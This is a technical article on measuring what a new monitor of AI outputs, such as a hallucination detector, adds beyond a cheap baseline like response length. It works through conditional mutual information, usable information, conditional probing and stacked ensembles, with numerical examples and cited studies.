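# Conditional mutual information and ensemble gain as measures of what a new monitor adds to a baseline

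## Monitors, baseline scores and the question of redundancy

A monitor is a procedure that scores each of an AI system's outputs or interactions, with higher scores for more suspicious cases. Developers use monitors to pick out cases to review, such as an answer with invented facts or a request for help with a crime. Some monitors detect hallucinations, which are fluent statements that lack support, either in fact or in the text the system was given. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 hallucination detectors, describes each detector as assigning one number to each response, with a higher number meaning a higher risk of hallucination.

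Evaluating a monitor requires at least some cases whose true labels are known. The label, Y, is 1 for a positive case (one the monitor should catch) and 0 for a negative case. The new monitor's score is M. Usually a score that is easier to compute is already available, such as the output of an existing classifier or the number of words in the response. This is the baseline score, B. A new monitor can do well on its own and still add nothing to B, because M may mostly reflect something B already measures, such as the word count.

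The usual measure of a monitor on its own is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) resolves ties at random, which gives the same result on average. Suppose the score is word count, two hallucinated answers have 300 and 120 words, and two correct answers have 120 and 40. Of the four possible pairs, the hallucinated answer is longer in three and ties in one, so the AUC is 3.5/4, or 0.875. A score unrelated to the label has an AUC of 0.5.

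### Response length as a hallucination detector

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared response length with hallucination detectors that need far more computation. Two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered questions from three standard datasets. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and refusals counted as hallucinations. On Mistral's answers, the length of a single response had an average AUC of 0.693. Eigenscore, which samples ten answers and measures their consistency using the model's internal representations, had 0.694. The average length of the sampled answers reached 0.713, and only semantic entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning, did better (0.732).

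Length did less well on Llama, where the length of a single response had an AUC of 0.671, the lowest of the eight scores compared. Perplexity, which is high when the model gave its own words low probability, had an AUC of 0.784.

Eigenscore also correlates strongly with length, at 0.894 for Mistral and 0.826 for Llama. *The Illusion of Progress* treats correlations this high as a sign that such detectors may mostly measure length. That suspicion is reasonable, but the correlations do not establish it. Even at 0.894, length leaves about a fifth of the variance in Eigenscore linearly unexplained (1 − 0.894² ≈ 0.20), and whatever is useful in Eigenscore may lie in that fifth. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) discuss a detector whose correlation with length is 0.61, and they likewise write that correlation alone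 does not establish that length explains the detector's performance or that combining scores would improve detection.

How well length predicts errors is also disputed. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) kept the detectors fixed and varied the source of the labels. Length was competitive with the other detectors when the labels came from an answer's word overlap or embedding similarity with a reference answer, but it came last when a language model judged the answers. Some overlap measures mark long answers down whether or not they are correct, which raises the AUC of a length score because length predicts the labelling mistakes. Their formal result covers any label errors that correlate with a monitor's score, which push its AUC in a definite direction. Errors independent of the score add noise and may pull AUCs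 towards 0.5, but they do not favour one monitor over another.

Bad labels cannot be the whole explanation. RAGTruth is a dataset of responses that models wrote from a supplied text, in which human annotators marked the unsupported passages. Agnimo and colleagues ran 46 uncertainty estimators on it, along with a plain count of tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes). For Llama 2 13B, the token count was the strongest signal, with an AUC of 0.75. Part of the reason is probably that a response is labeled positive if it contains at least one unsupported passage, and a longer response has more room for one. If each sentence had an independent 5% chance of containing an unsupported claim, a two-sentence response would be positive about 10% of the time and a twenty-sentence response about 64%.

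*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.782 for output length as a predictor of hallucination, across 15,408 outputs from six models that interpret chest X-rays, and 0.908 for one of the six. On yes-or-no questions alone, the AUC was 0.449, slightly worse than chance. Some of the 0.782 must therefore come from the mix of questions. Requests for a diagnosis drew long answers, nearly all with some hallucination, while yes-or-no questions drew short answers with far fewer hallucinations. Length partly stood in for question type, which anyone running the system would already know. So length, like a more elaborate detector, can be tested for what it adds to a simpler baseline such as question type.

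Other baselines besides length can also compete with monitors while using little compute. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), a baseline built on the overlap of word sequences between sampled answers had an AUC of 0.836 on trivia questions for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 0.691 for semantic entropy. For Qwen2.5 3B, semantic entropy scored higher, with 0.892 against 0.873 for the baseline. Each comparison used only 200 questions.

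### Log loss, entropy and strata

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying all of a monitor's scores by ten would not change it. Log loss applies to a predictor that gives a probability for each case, and it depends on the probabilities themselves. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true label, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. A predictor that assigns 80% probability to "positive" has a loss of 0.32 bits if the case is positive and 2.32 bits if it is negative.

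Entropy measures how uncertain a label is before anyone has seen it. For a label that is positive with probability p, the entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This comes to 1 bit when p is 50% and 0.29 bits when p is 5%. The best possible predictor outputs the true probability given all the information it has, and its expected log loss equals the entropy that remains given that information. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) relies on this equality but cautions that it holds for an idealized monitor with unlimited capacity, and that a practical monitor can do worse.

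A stratum is a group of cases with the same or nearly the same baseline score. Agnimo and colleagues divided the RAGTruth responses into five strata by length. For Llama 2 13B, the share of responses with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Within the fifths, token count ranked responses only slightly better than chance, with mean AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57. A monitor that ranks responses well within such a stratum must use something other than length.

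### One thousand outputs

In an invented example, a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 140 are positive. The baseline score is either high or low, which divides the outputs into two strata. The new monitor M either flags an output or does not.

| Baseline stratum | Outputs | Positives | Positives M flags | Negatives | Negatives M flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 20 |
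| Low | 800 | 40 | 4 | 760 | 76 |
| Both | 1,000 | 140 | 84 | 860 | 96 |

There are 140 × 860 = 120,400 pairs of one positive and one negative. M ranks the positive higher when it flags the positive but not the negative, which happens in 84 × 764 = 64,176 pairs. It gives both the same score in 50,848 pairs, each of which counts as half. The total is 89,600, so the AUC is 89,600/120,400 = 0.744. For a score with two values, the AUC also equals (1 + 0.600 − 0.112)/2, where 0.600 is the share of positives that the monitor flags and 0.112 is its false positive rate, the share of negatives that it flags.

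The same count for the baseline gives 76,000 pairs with the positive in the high stratum and the negative in the low one, and 40,400 ties, each of which counts as half a pair. B alone therefore has an AUC of 0.799.

So M is the weaker monitor. Is it redundant? It is if, for someone who knows B, M carries no further information about Y. In the terms of probability theory, Y and M are then conditionally independent given B:

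P(Y = 1 | B, M) = P(Y = 1 | B)

for every combination of scores that occurs. In the low stratum this holds. M flags 10% of the positives and 10% of the negatives there, and an output has a 5% chance of being positive with or without a flag. In the high stratum it fails badly. An output there has a 50% chance of being positive before anyone consults M, 80% if M flags it and 20% if M does not. M is not redundant, and everything it adds concerns the 200 outputs that the baseline already rates as suspicious.

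The standalone AUCs, 0.744 for M and 0.799 for the baseline, are not enough to determine whether M adds information to the baseline. A monitor C that is a noisy copy of the baseline can have the same AUC as M. In the high stratum, C flags 84 of the 100 positives and 84 of the 100 negatives. In the low stratum, it flags 1 of the 40 positives and 19 of the 760 negatives, which is 2.5% of each. Overall, C flags 85 of the 140 positives and 103 of the 860 negatives, which gives an AUC of 0.744. But C is fully redundant, because within each stratum its flag doesn't change the probability that an output is positive, which stays at 50% in the high stratum and 5% in the low one.

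### A better monitor and a useful addition

Medical statisticians met this problem long before anyone built monitors for language models, because doctors regularly get new blood tests and tumour markers on top of age, stage and the older tests. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, distinguish adding to the established markers from replacing them. To learn whether a new marker adds to the established ones, one compares a model that uses only the established markers with a model that uses both. Comparing the established markers with the new marker alone shows whether it could replace them. For the question of addition, their null hypothesis is conditional independence, the condition that defines redundancy above.

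M shows that a monitor can score below the baseline and still add to it. A monitor can also score above the baseline and add nothing, which is easier to overlook. In Wang and Li's data, the hallucination rate does not rise steadily with length. It is 59.1% in the shortest fifth of outputs, 34.6% in the next, and then 74.7%, 92.9% and 97.3%. If the fifths are ranked by length, these rates imply an AUC of about 0.77. A monitor that ranked the shortest fifth above the second-shortest, and otherwise ranked by length, would reach about 0.81. It would beat length but be completely redundant given length, because its score can be computed from length alone. A user who already had the baseline could get the same improvement by swapping those two fifths in the ranking.

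A user who can run only one monitor needs to know whether the new monitor is better than the baseline. A user who will run the baseline anyway, which is easy with length because it takes almost no computation, needs to know what the new monitor adds to it. Much of the evidence on hallucination detectors consists of tables that rank detectors side by side, with length as one of them. These tables help answer the first question but are only weak evidence on the second, even where length ranks first.

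*Beyond Molecular Classification*, a 2026 review of prognostic markers in endometrial cancer, distinguishes more finely between claims about a marker. The marker may be associated with the outcome. It may still be associated after adjustment for the tumour's molecular class, which is the established baseline in that field. It may separate outcomes among patients of the same class, or it may improve a prediction model's performance. The review separates these claims because evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. A standalone AUC is evidence only of an association with the outcome.

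Three measures quantify what a monitor M adds to a baseline score B for predicting Y. Conditional mutual information, written I(Y;M|B), is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning M when B is already known. In the example, it is 0.056 bits per output. Ensemble gain is the performance of a stack, a predictor fitted to combine B and M into one score, minus the performance of B alone. The example measures performance by AUC, as *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* does, and the gain is 0.025. Within-stratum AUC is the AUC of M among cases with the same baseline score. In the example, it is 0.80 in the high stratum and 0.50 in the low one.

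## Conditional mutual information given the baseline score

Conditional mutual information is the difference between two entropies:

I(Y;M|B) = H(Y|B) − H(Y|B,M).

H(Y|B) is the average uncertainty about the label once the baseline score is known. It is the entropy of the label within each group of outputs that share a baseline score, averaged over the groups and weighted by group size. H(Y|B,M) is the same average over groups that share both scores, so it measures the uncertainty left once M is also known.

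In the example of 1,000 outputs, the label has an entropy of 1 bit in the high stratum (20% of outputs, half of them positive) and 0.286 bits in the low one (80% of outputs, 5% of them positive). H(Y|B) is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.429 bits. M's flag changes the chance of a positive only in the high stratum, to 80% for the half it flags and 20% for the rest. The entropy is 0.722 bits in both halves, since entropy is the same for p and 1 − p. This gives

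I(Y;M|B) = 0.2 × (1 − 0.722) = 0.056 bits per output,

which is about 13% of the 0.429 bits of uncertainty that the baseline leaves.

### The drop in log loss

The same 0.056 bits is the improvement in log loss that the best possible predictor gets from M. Take a group of outputs in which a share p is positive, and a predictor that gives each of them a probability q of being positive. Its expected log loss in the group is

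−p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂(1 − q).

The expected log loss is smallest when q = p, where it equals the entropy of the group. In the high stratum, for instance, predicting 50% for every output gives an average log loss of 1 bit, while predicting 80% gives 1.32 bits.

The best predictor that uses only B therefore predicts 50% in the high stratum and 5% in the low one, and its average log loss is H(Y|B), or 0.429 bits. The best predictor that uses both scores predicts 80% or 20% in the high stratum, depending on M's flag, and 5% in the low one. Its average log loss is H(Y|B,M), just under 0.374 bits. Subtracting the second loss from the first gives I(Y;M|B). *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) proves this identity for a system that chooses which feature of a case to measure next, given the features it has already measured.

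The 0.056 bits are an average over cases in which M improves the prediction and cases in which it makes the prediction worse. M's flag is right for 160 of the 200 outputs in the high stratum. For these, the probability assigned to the true label rises from 50% to 80%, which reduces log loss by 0.678 bits each. For the other 40, it falls from 50% to 20%, which increases log loss by 1.322 bits each. The average reduction in that stratum is therefore 0.8 × 0.678 − 0.2 × 1.322 = 0.278 bits per output.

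Some results of a monitor can also be more informative than others. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* gives an example of a medical test with three possible results, which provide 0.227, 0.343 and 0.625 bits about the patient's disease. The average, weighted by how often each result occurs, is 0.345 bits. A monitor with a low average could likewise have one rare result that is very informative.

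A fitted predictor can fall short of the best possible one. Suppose a predictor trained on B and M is overconfident, giving 98% to flagged outputs in the high stratum and 2% to unflagged ones. Its log loss there is 1.15 bits, worse than the 1 bit it would get by ignoring M. M still carries 0.056 bits per output, but the predictor's errors add 0.086 bits of loss per output. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) derives the general condition for a model that learns from human corrections. The model's log loss improves on average only if the information gained exceeds the increase in its excess loss (its loss above that of the best predictor).

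The equality with mutual information holds only for log loss, so the choice of log loss needs a justification. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) defines the benefit of side information, meaning any extra information available for the prediction, as the best achievable loss without it minus the best achievable loss with it. The paper requires that transforming the target, for instance by merging some of its categories, not raise the measured benefit if the transformation preserves all the information the target contains about the side information. Up to a constant factor, only conditional mutual information meets this requirement when the target has three or more categories, but many other measures also meet it when the target has two.

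A monitor's label has two categories, so this argument allows squared error as well as log loss. In the example, adding M to B lowers the best predictor's squared error from 0.088 to 0.070, a 20% reduction, compared with 13% for log loss. The choice of loss affects how large M's contribution looks, but not whether M is redundant. *MinShap* (2026) proves that for any strictly proper loss, meaning one that only the true probability minimizes in expectation, extra variables bring no improvement exactly when the label is conditionally independent of them given the original variables.

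### The ceiling and the base rate

Entropy cannot be negative, so I(Y;M|B) cannot exceed H(Y|B). A monitor that made no errors would add exactly H(Y|B), which is 0.429 bits in the example. The low stratum contains only 40 of the 140 positives, but it is so large that it accounts for more than half of this entropy (0.229 bits). M adds nothing in the low stratum, so it could add at most 0.2 bits, even if it made no errors in the high stratum.

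Conditional mutual information has a very low ceiling when positives are rare. If 0.1% of outputs are positive, the entropy of the label is 0.0114 bits before any scoring. No monitor or combination of monitors can provide more information about the label than that per output on average, and a useful baseline lowers the ceiling further.

This makes bits hard to compare across datasets. *Mutual Information as a Performance Measure for Binary Predictors* (Hughes, Kopetzky and McRoberts, 2020) points out that the mutual information between a binary test and a condition depends on the test's sensitivity, its specificity and the prevalence of the condition. Suppose the baseline is useless and a monitor flags 80% of positives and 20% of negatives, as M does in the high stratum. The monitor provides 0.278 bits per output when half the outputs are positive but only 0.0012 bits when 0.1% are, although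 its AUC is 0.80 in both cases.

Dividing the conditional mutual information by H(Y|B) gives the share of the remaining uncertainty that M removes. This ratio runs from 0, when M is redundant given B, to 1, when B and M together determine the label. Statisticians call its unconditional version the uncertainty coefficient. M adds only 0.0012 bits, but that is 10.5% of the 0.0114 bits available.

Dividing by H(Y|B) only partly removes the effect of the base rate. The same monitor removes 27.8% of the uncertainty when half the outputs are positive, so the ratio still falls by more than half. The ratio can also overstate what a monitor adds. If the baseline already identifies nearly every positive, H(Y|B) is close to zero, and M can remove most of it while changing very few predictions. Reporting the bits, the ratio and the base rate together is therefore safer.

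Developers often test monitors on sets with many more positives than the system produces in use, so neither the number of bits nor the ratio from such a test carries over to deployment. If M would flag the same shares of positives and negatives in each stratum in deployment, one can recompute both measures from those shares and the number of positives and negatives expected in each stratum. The shares may differ, since the positives in a test set are often more blatant than those that occur naturally.

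### Unique information and synergy

M could add information about the label to B in two ways. It might carry information that B lacks, or it might be informative only to someone who also knows B. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second way with two letters, one encrypted and the other explaining how to decrypt it. The message can be read only with both letters. If both contained the same unencrypted message, the second would be redundant.

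Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, separates these contributions. It divides the information that two sources jointly carry about a target into redundant information (available from either source), information unique to each source, and synergistic information (available only from both together). For a monitor and a baseline,

I(Y;M) = unique to M + redundant,

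I(Y;M|B) = unique to M + synergistic.

Someone who knows B already has the redundant information, so learning M adds the information unique to M and the synergistic information, which requires both scores. In the running example, M alone carries 0.110 bits about the label, but adds only 0.056 bits once B is known. The difference of 0.054 bits is the redundant information minus the synergistic information.

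Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, give an example with one bit of each kind. The target is the outcome of three fair coin flips. The first source contains the first flip, the second flip, and a scrambled third flip, which is reversed or left alone depending on a fourth coin. The second source contains the second flip and the fourth coin. Given the second source, the first source provides two bits about the target. One is the first flip, which is unique to the first source. The other is the third flip, which is synergistic because recovering it takes both the scrambled flip and the fourth coin.

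Most cases are harder to divide into the four parts. Information theory gives only three equations for them, so any decomposition needs a further definition, usually of redundancy. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposed approaches and find no consensus on the best one. Several of the properties researchers want from a definition contradict each other, and *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) reports more contradictions.

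The disagreement can be large even for very simple data. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) discusses a target that is 1 only when two independent fair bits are both 1. Each alone provides 0.311 bits of information about the target. Established definitions put the redundant part anywhere from 0 to 0.311 bits, so the part unique to each ranges from 0.311 bits down to 0. The conditional mutual information is 0.5 bits under all of these definitions, because the synergistic part grows by as much as the unique part shrinks.

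The running example has the same ambiguity. Under a definition that Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2014, M has no unique information if adding random noise to B could produce a score with the same relation to the label as M's. That is possible here, because flagging a random five-sixths of the high stratum and a random sixtieth of the low stratum would flag 84 positives and 96 negatives on average, which are M's totals. All 0.056 bits are therefore synergistic under this definition, but they are all unique to M under the Hi-Fi definition that Van Santen and colleagues analyze, which makes redundancy and synergy as small as possible.

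Researchers who apply the decomposition to AI models have to pick one of these definitions. Halder and colleagues use the one from Bertschinger and colleagues, and *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) applies the same one to 26 models. A claim that a monitor has "unique" information is hard to interpret without a stated definition. The sum of the unique and synergistic parts doesn't depend on the definition, and it is what matters to someone who will have both scores.

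### The baseline's score and the baseline's input

B is a score, usually a single number computed from a much richer input, so conditioning on B is very different from conditioning on all the input available to the baseline.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, makes the point about monitors that read a model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes as it processes text. Let O be everything that an observer without access to the activations can see, and let the activations A be a deterministic function of O. Then

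I(Y;A|O) = 0.

Anyone who knows O could compute A, so learning A cannot change the probability of the label. With unlimited computing power and the right decision rule, an observer who knows O could do at least as well as any monitor that reads A.

Like a monitor that reads activations, a text classifier that reads O has zero conditional information given O, and so does a word count of O. The same is true of a monitor that samples extra answers from the same model, provided the sampling randomness is independent of the label given O. If "redundant" meant "redundant given the whole input", all of these monitors would be redundant, and the term would be useless for choosing between them.

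The activations can be informative about the label even when the baseline's score is known. If B is word count, two 120-word responses have the same score, but their texts and activations differ, and the activations may help distinguish a false response from a true one. I(Y;A|B) can then be as large as I(Y;O|B), the information about the label that is in the input but not in the word count.

Positive conditional information therefore shows only that M extracts information about the label that is not in B's score. A better text classifier might have extracted the same information, so the result does not show that the activations contain something absent from the text, let alone that they reveal a hidden intention. For this reason, Gao describes a gain over a stated text baseline as "restricted predictive value." His experiments include cases where activations improve detection over such a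 baseline.

The zero also depends on O being complete. A company might run a model with a system prompt (operator instructions that precede the user's text) but omit it from the logs given to the text monitor. The activations depend on the prompt, so they can carry information about the label that the logged text lacks. Gao asks that anyone claiming added information state such omissions. Otherwise, readers could mistake a gain from access to a missing document for a gain from access to the model's internals.

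### Usable information

Gao's result assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, and real monitors have limits. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limits into the definition of information. They start from a family V of allowed predictors, such as all logistic regressions or all neural networks of a certain size. The V-entropy of the label given an input X is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in the family can achieve:

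H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)],

where f[X](Y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the true label. Usable information, or V-information, is the resulting drop in log loss:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

The family V must allow a predictor to ignore its input, which guarantees that usable information is never negative on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that it can be negative for a single case, when the model would have predicted that case better without the input. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

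Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with any label, because unlimited computation could recover one from the other. But the encrypted message has almost no usable information for a family of ordinary language-processing models, and decrypting it creates some. In their terms, this violates the data processing inequality, the rule that computing on data cannot add information. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses V-information to test datasets, has the same mathematics but does not call this a violation, because a feature computed from the input only makes existing information easier to use.

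Similarly, a small linear classifier may get far more from a model's activations than from the raw text, even though the text contains all the information in the activations. The model has already done a lot of computation on the text to produce them. A monitor can therefore be worth adding because it makes information easier to extract.

The amount of usable information depends on the family, and it can be larger or smaller than the conditional mutual information. It is larger in an example based on Wang and Li's chest X-ray data, where the hallucination rate falls from the shortest fifth of outputs to the next and then rises. Suppose M gives each output the log-odds of the hallucination rate in its length fifth. The fifth determines M, so M's conditional mutual information given the fifth is zero. But a logistic regression on the number of the fifth, from 1 to 5, can only predict a rate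 that rises or falls steadily. Its best log loss is about 0.720 bits, which drops to 0.654 bits when M is added as an input, so M adds 0.065 bits of usable information for that family.

In the example of 1,000 outputs, by contrast, the gain is smaller than the conditional mutual information if the ensemble is a logistic regression with one weight for the baseline stratum, one for M's flag, and no interaction term. Such a model must shift the log-odds by the same amount for a flag in either stratum, although the flag is very informative in the high stratum and uninformative in the low one. The best model of this kind gains 0.038 bits from M, about two-thirds of the 0.056 bits available.

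A report of usable information should therefore name the family, preferably one that the monitor's user would employ in practice. The restriction to a family also helps with estimation. Ordinary mutual information is hard to estimate for inputs with many dimensions, but Xu and colleagues prove error bounds for estimates of V-information that tighten as the sample grows, provided the family is not too complex.

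### Conditional probing

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extends usable information to the case where a baseline is already known. The paper is about probing the internal representations of language models. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a representation. Researchers often train one probe on the representation and another on a baseline, such as word embeddings that don't depend on context, and take the difference in performance.

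Hewitt and colleagues point out that subtraction can give the wrong answer. For example, a representation might encode part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words are not ambiguous, so the probe on the representation does worse than the probe on the baseline, and the difference is negative even though the representation contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

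In conditional probing, one also trains two probes, but both receive the baseline. One probe takes the baseline together with the representation. The other takes the baseline together with a row of zeros in place of the representation. If performance is measured by log loss, the improvement estimates

I_V(R→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R),

where R is the representation. This has the same form as I(Y;M|B), with the best predictor in a family replacing the best predictor of any kind.

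The two methods also differ in the running example. M alone carries 0.110 bits and B alone carries 0.155, so subtraction gives −0.045 bits, while the conditional mutual information is 0.056. The gap of 0.101 bits is what B would add for someone who already had M. In general,

[H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R)] − [H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|R)] = H_V(Y|R) − H_V(Y|B,R),

and the right-hand side is the usable information that the baseline adds to the representation. Subtracting standalone performances penalizes a representation, or a monitor, by exactly this amount.

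Hewitt and colleagues tested the method with linear probes on two language models, ELMo and RoBERTa. The baseline was each model's input layer, which represents words without their context. The table gives results for part of speech and for dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical relation to another word in the sentence. The RoBERTa figures are differences between the V-entropies that Hewitt and colleagues report.

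| Model and layer | Part of speech, subtraction (bits) | Part of speech, conditional (bits) | Dependency label, subtraction (bits) | Dependency label, conditional (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| RoBERTa, layer 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 | 0.841 | 0.873 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 | 0.722 | 0.784 |

Subtracting the baseline suggests that RoBERTa loses a fifth of its part-of-speech information between layers 4 and 12 (from 0.219 to 0.175 bits), but conditional probing shows a fall of only 3% (from 0.226 to 0.219 bits). The later layers mostly lose information that the input layer already provides. Adding the input layer improves the probe by 0.045 bits at layer 12, compared with 0.008 bits at layer 4.

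For dependency labels, conditioning reduces the fall but does not remove it. In RoBERTa, the fall is 0.119 bits by subtraction and 0.089 bits by conditional probing. For named entities and sentence sentiment, the trend across layers is about the same with either method. Conditioning on the baseline changed the conclusion for one kind of property but not for others, and a reader could not have told which from the subtracted figures.

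A difference as small as 0.01 bits in these results may mean nothing, because training does not always find the best probe in the family and a finite test set adds noise. In theory, the conditional figure is never below the subtracted one, because adding the baseline cannot reduce the usable information. But for sentiment in ELMo's first layer, the conditional figure is 0.17 bits and the subtracted one is 0.18.

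The same method works for monitors, with the scores B and M in place of representations, and it is easier to apply. A layer of RoBERTa has hundreds of dimensions, and using a linear probe strongly limits what one can extract from it. With only two scores, a modest amount of labeled data can support a flexible family of predictors, in which the effect of M's score can depend on the baseline score. The usable information should then be close to I(Y;M|B).

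## Ensemble gain from combining the two scores

Someone deciding whether to run a second monitor usually wants to know how many more positives the two monitors would catch together, and a number of bits does not answer that. Ensemble gain comes closer. To measure it, one fits a stack to B and M and compares it with something simpler, which need not be B alone:

ensemble gain = performance of the stack − performance of the comparator.

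Measured in log loss, the best possible stack of B and M improves on the best predictor from B alone by I(Y;M|B). With other measures, such as AUC or the share of positives caught at a given false positive rate, the gain is in different units and does not necessarily rise and fall with I(Y;M|B).

In the example of 1,000 outputs, the best stack ranks the high stratum's flagged outputs first (80% positive), then its unflagged outputs (20%), then the whole low stratum (5%). This ranking orders 99,200 of the 120,400 pairs correctly, counting ties as half, so its AUC is 0.824, a gain of 0.025 over the baseline's 0.799. The 3,000 pairs it gains all come from the high stratum, where M's flag separates outputs that have the same baseline score.

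### The comparator

The same stack gains 0.080 over M alone. A developer who reports only that "combining the monitors raised the AUC by 0.08" is correct, but the gain is that large mostly because M is weak.

A stricter comparison measures the stack's gain over the better of the two monitors. In the example, the better monitor is the baseline, so the gain is still 0.025. The choice of comparator matters when M is the stronger monitor. Suppose M had an AUC of 0.90 and B added nothing to it. The stack would gain 0.101 over B but nothing over M, so it would make sense to replace B with M rather than run both.

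The stack of B and M can also be compared with a baseline of equal cost. If M requires a call to a second language model, the same money might pay for a larger version of the baseline classifier. If that classifier had an AUC of 0.84, the stack's AUC would be 0.016 lower. M would still carry information that B lacks, but the larger classifier would be a better use of the money.

The comparator also needs to be fitted as carefully as the stack. In Wang and Li's chest X-ray data, the redundant monitor that only reorders the length fifths would show an AUC gain of 0.048 over raw length. The gain disappears if the comparator is the best predictor from length instead of raw length. Conditional probing avoids this problem because both of its probes come from the same family.

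### The likelihood ratio of the pair

The best way to combine two scores is to rank cases by the likelihood ratio of the pair,

Λ(b, m) = P(B = b, M = m | Y = 1) / P(B = b, M = m | Y = 0).

The likelihood ratio Λ is how many times more common a pair of scores is among positives than among negatives. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is positive given both scores are Λ times the odds before scoring, so ranking cases by Λ gives the same order as ranking them by their probability of being positive given both scores. In the example, Λ is 24.6 for flagged outputs in the high stratum, 1.54 for unflagged outputs in the high stratum, and 0.32 for all outputs in the low stratum.

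Its optimality follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) states that thresholding the likelihood ratio catches the most positives under a cap on the false positive rate. The textbook assumes continuous scores. When many cases share a score, the rule may have to flag a random subset of the cases at the threshold.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of positives caught against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The AUC is the area under this curve. The lemma therefore implies that no other function of B and M has a higher ROC curve at any point. *Combining several screening tests* draws this conclusion for disease markers, where the optimal score is the probability of disease given all the markers.

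### Stacking

In practice the likelihood ratio has to be estimated, and a common way to do this is a logistic regression on the two scores:

log-odds of a positive = w₀ + w₁B + w₂M + w₃BM.

The last term is the interaction, which allows the effect of M to depend on B. Without it, the best logistic regression in the running example misses about a third of the available bits. It gives probabilities of 70% and 30% in the high stratum, and 17% and 4% in the low stratum, where the true probability is 5% with or without a flag. But an ensemble can achieve the full gain in AUC even when its probabilities are badly off. This regression's AUC is 0.824, the same as the ideal stack's, because it orders the groups correctly in the high stratum. In the low stratum, M's flags are unrelated to the label, so ranking by them neither helps nor hurts on average.

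The general method comes from *Stacked Generalization* (Wolpert, 1992). It sets aside one labeled case, trains several predictors on the remaining cases, and records each predictor's guess for the case left out, along with the correct answer. Repeating this for every case produces a new dataset, which is used to train a second-level predictor to predict the correct answer from the guesses. For a new case, the original predictors, retrained on all the labeled cases, pass their guesses to the second-level predictor, which gives the final answer.

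Leaving cases out is important because a predictor usually does better on its own training cases than on new ones. A stack fitted to predictions on training cases would give too much weight to whichever predictor had overfitted most. This precaution is necessary for a classifier trained on the same labeled outputs, but not for a word count, which was never trained on the labels.

Wolpert shows that the "winner-takes-all" practice of choosing the predictor with the lowest cross-validation error is a special case of stacking. He also warns that stacking is not guaranteed to succeed, and that a single predictor will sometimes do better.

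*Issues in Stacked Generalization* later found that stacking classifiers worked best when the second level received their confidence, not just their predicted classes. For monitors, this favours giving the stack M's score instead of a yes-or-no flag. In *Stacked Regressions*, Breiman (1996) required the weights on the predictors to be non-negative. This constraint can discard useful information, though it seems natural for monitors, where a higher score means more suspicion. If a detector's score rises with length for reasons unrelated to the label, the best stack subtracts some of the length, which requires a negative weight on length.

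### Fixed rules

Some ensembles have no parameters to fit. One converts each score to a rank and averages the two ranks, so the scores need not share a scale. Another flags an output when either monitor flags it, and a third flags only when both do. The table applies these rules to the running example, where the baseline flags the high stratum. The last two columns show how many of the 140 positives each method catches at the same number of false positives, flagging at random within a tied group where necessary.

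| Method | AUC | Gain over B | Positives caught with 20 false positives | Positives caught with 176 false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 0.799 | – | 20 | 104 |
| M alone | 0.744 | −0.055 | 17.5 | 89.9 |
| Best stack | 0.824 | 0.025 | 80 | 104 |
| Mean of ranks | 0.819 | 0.020 | 80 | 104 |
| Either flags | 0.769 | −0.030 | 11.8 | 104 |
| Both flag | 0.774 | −0.025 | 80 | 91.1 |

The mean of ranks does slightly worse than the stack because it gives the same score to unflagged outputs in the high stratum (20% positive) and flagged outputs in the low stratum (5% positive). The gap can be much larger with a poor monitor. If M were a coin flip, averaging its ranks with the baseline's would lower the AUC from 0.799 to 0.724, whereas a stack with enough data would give M almost no weight.

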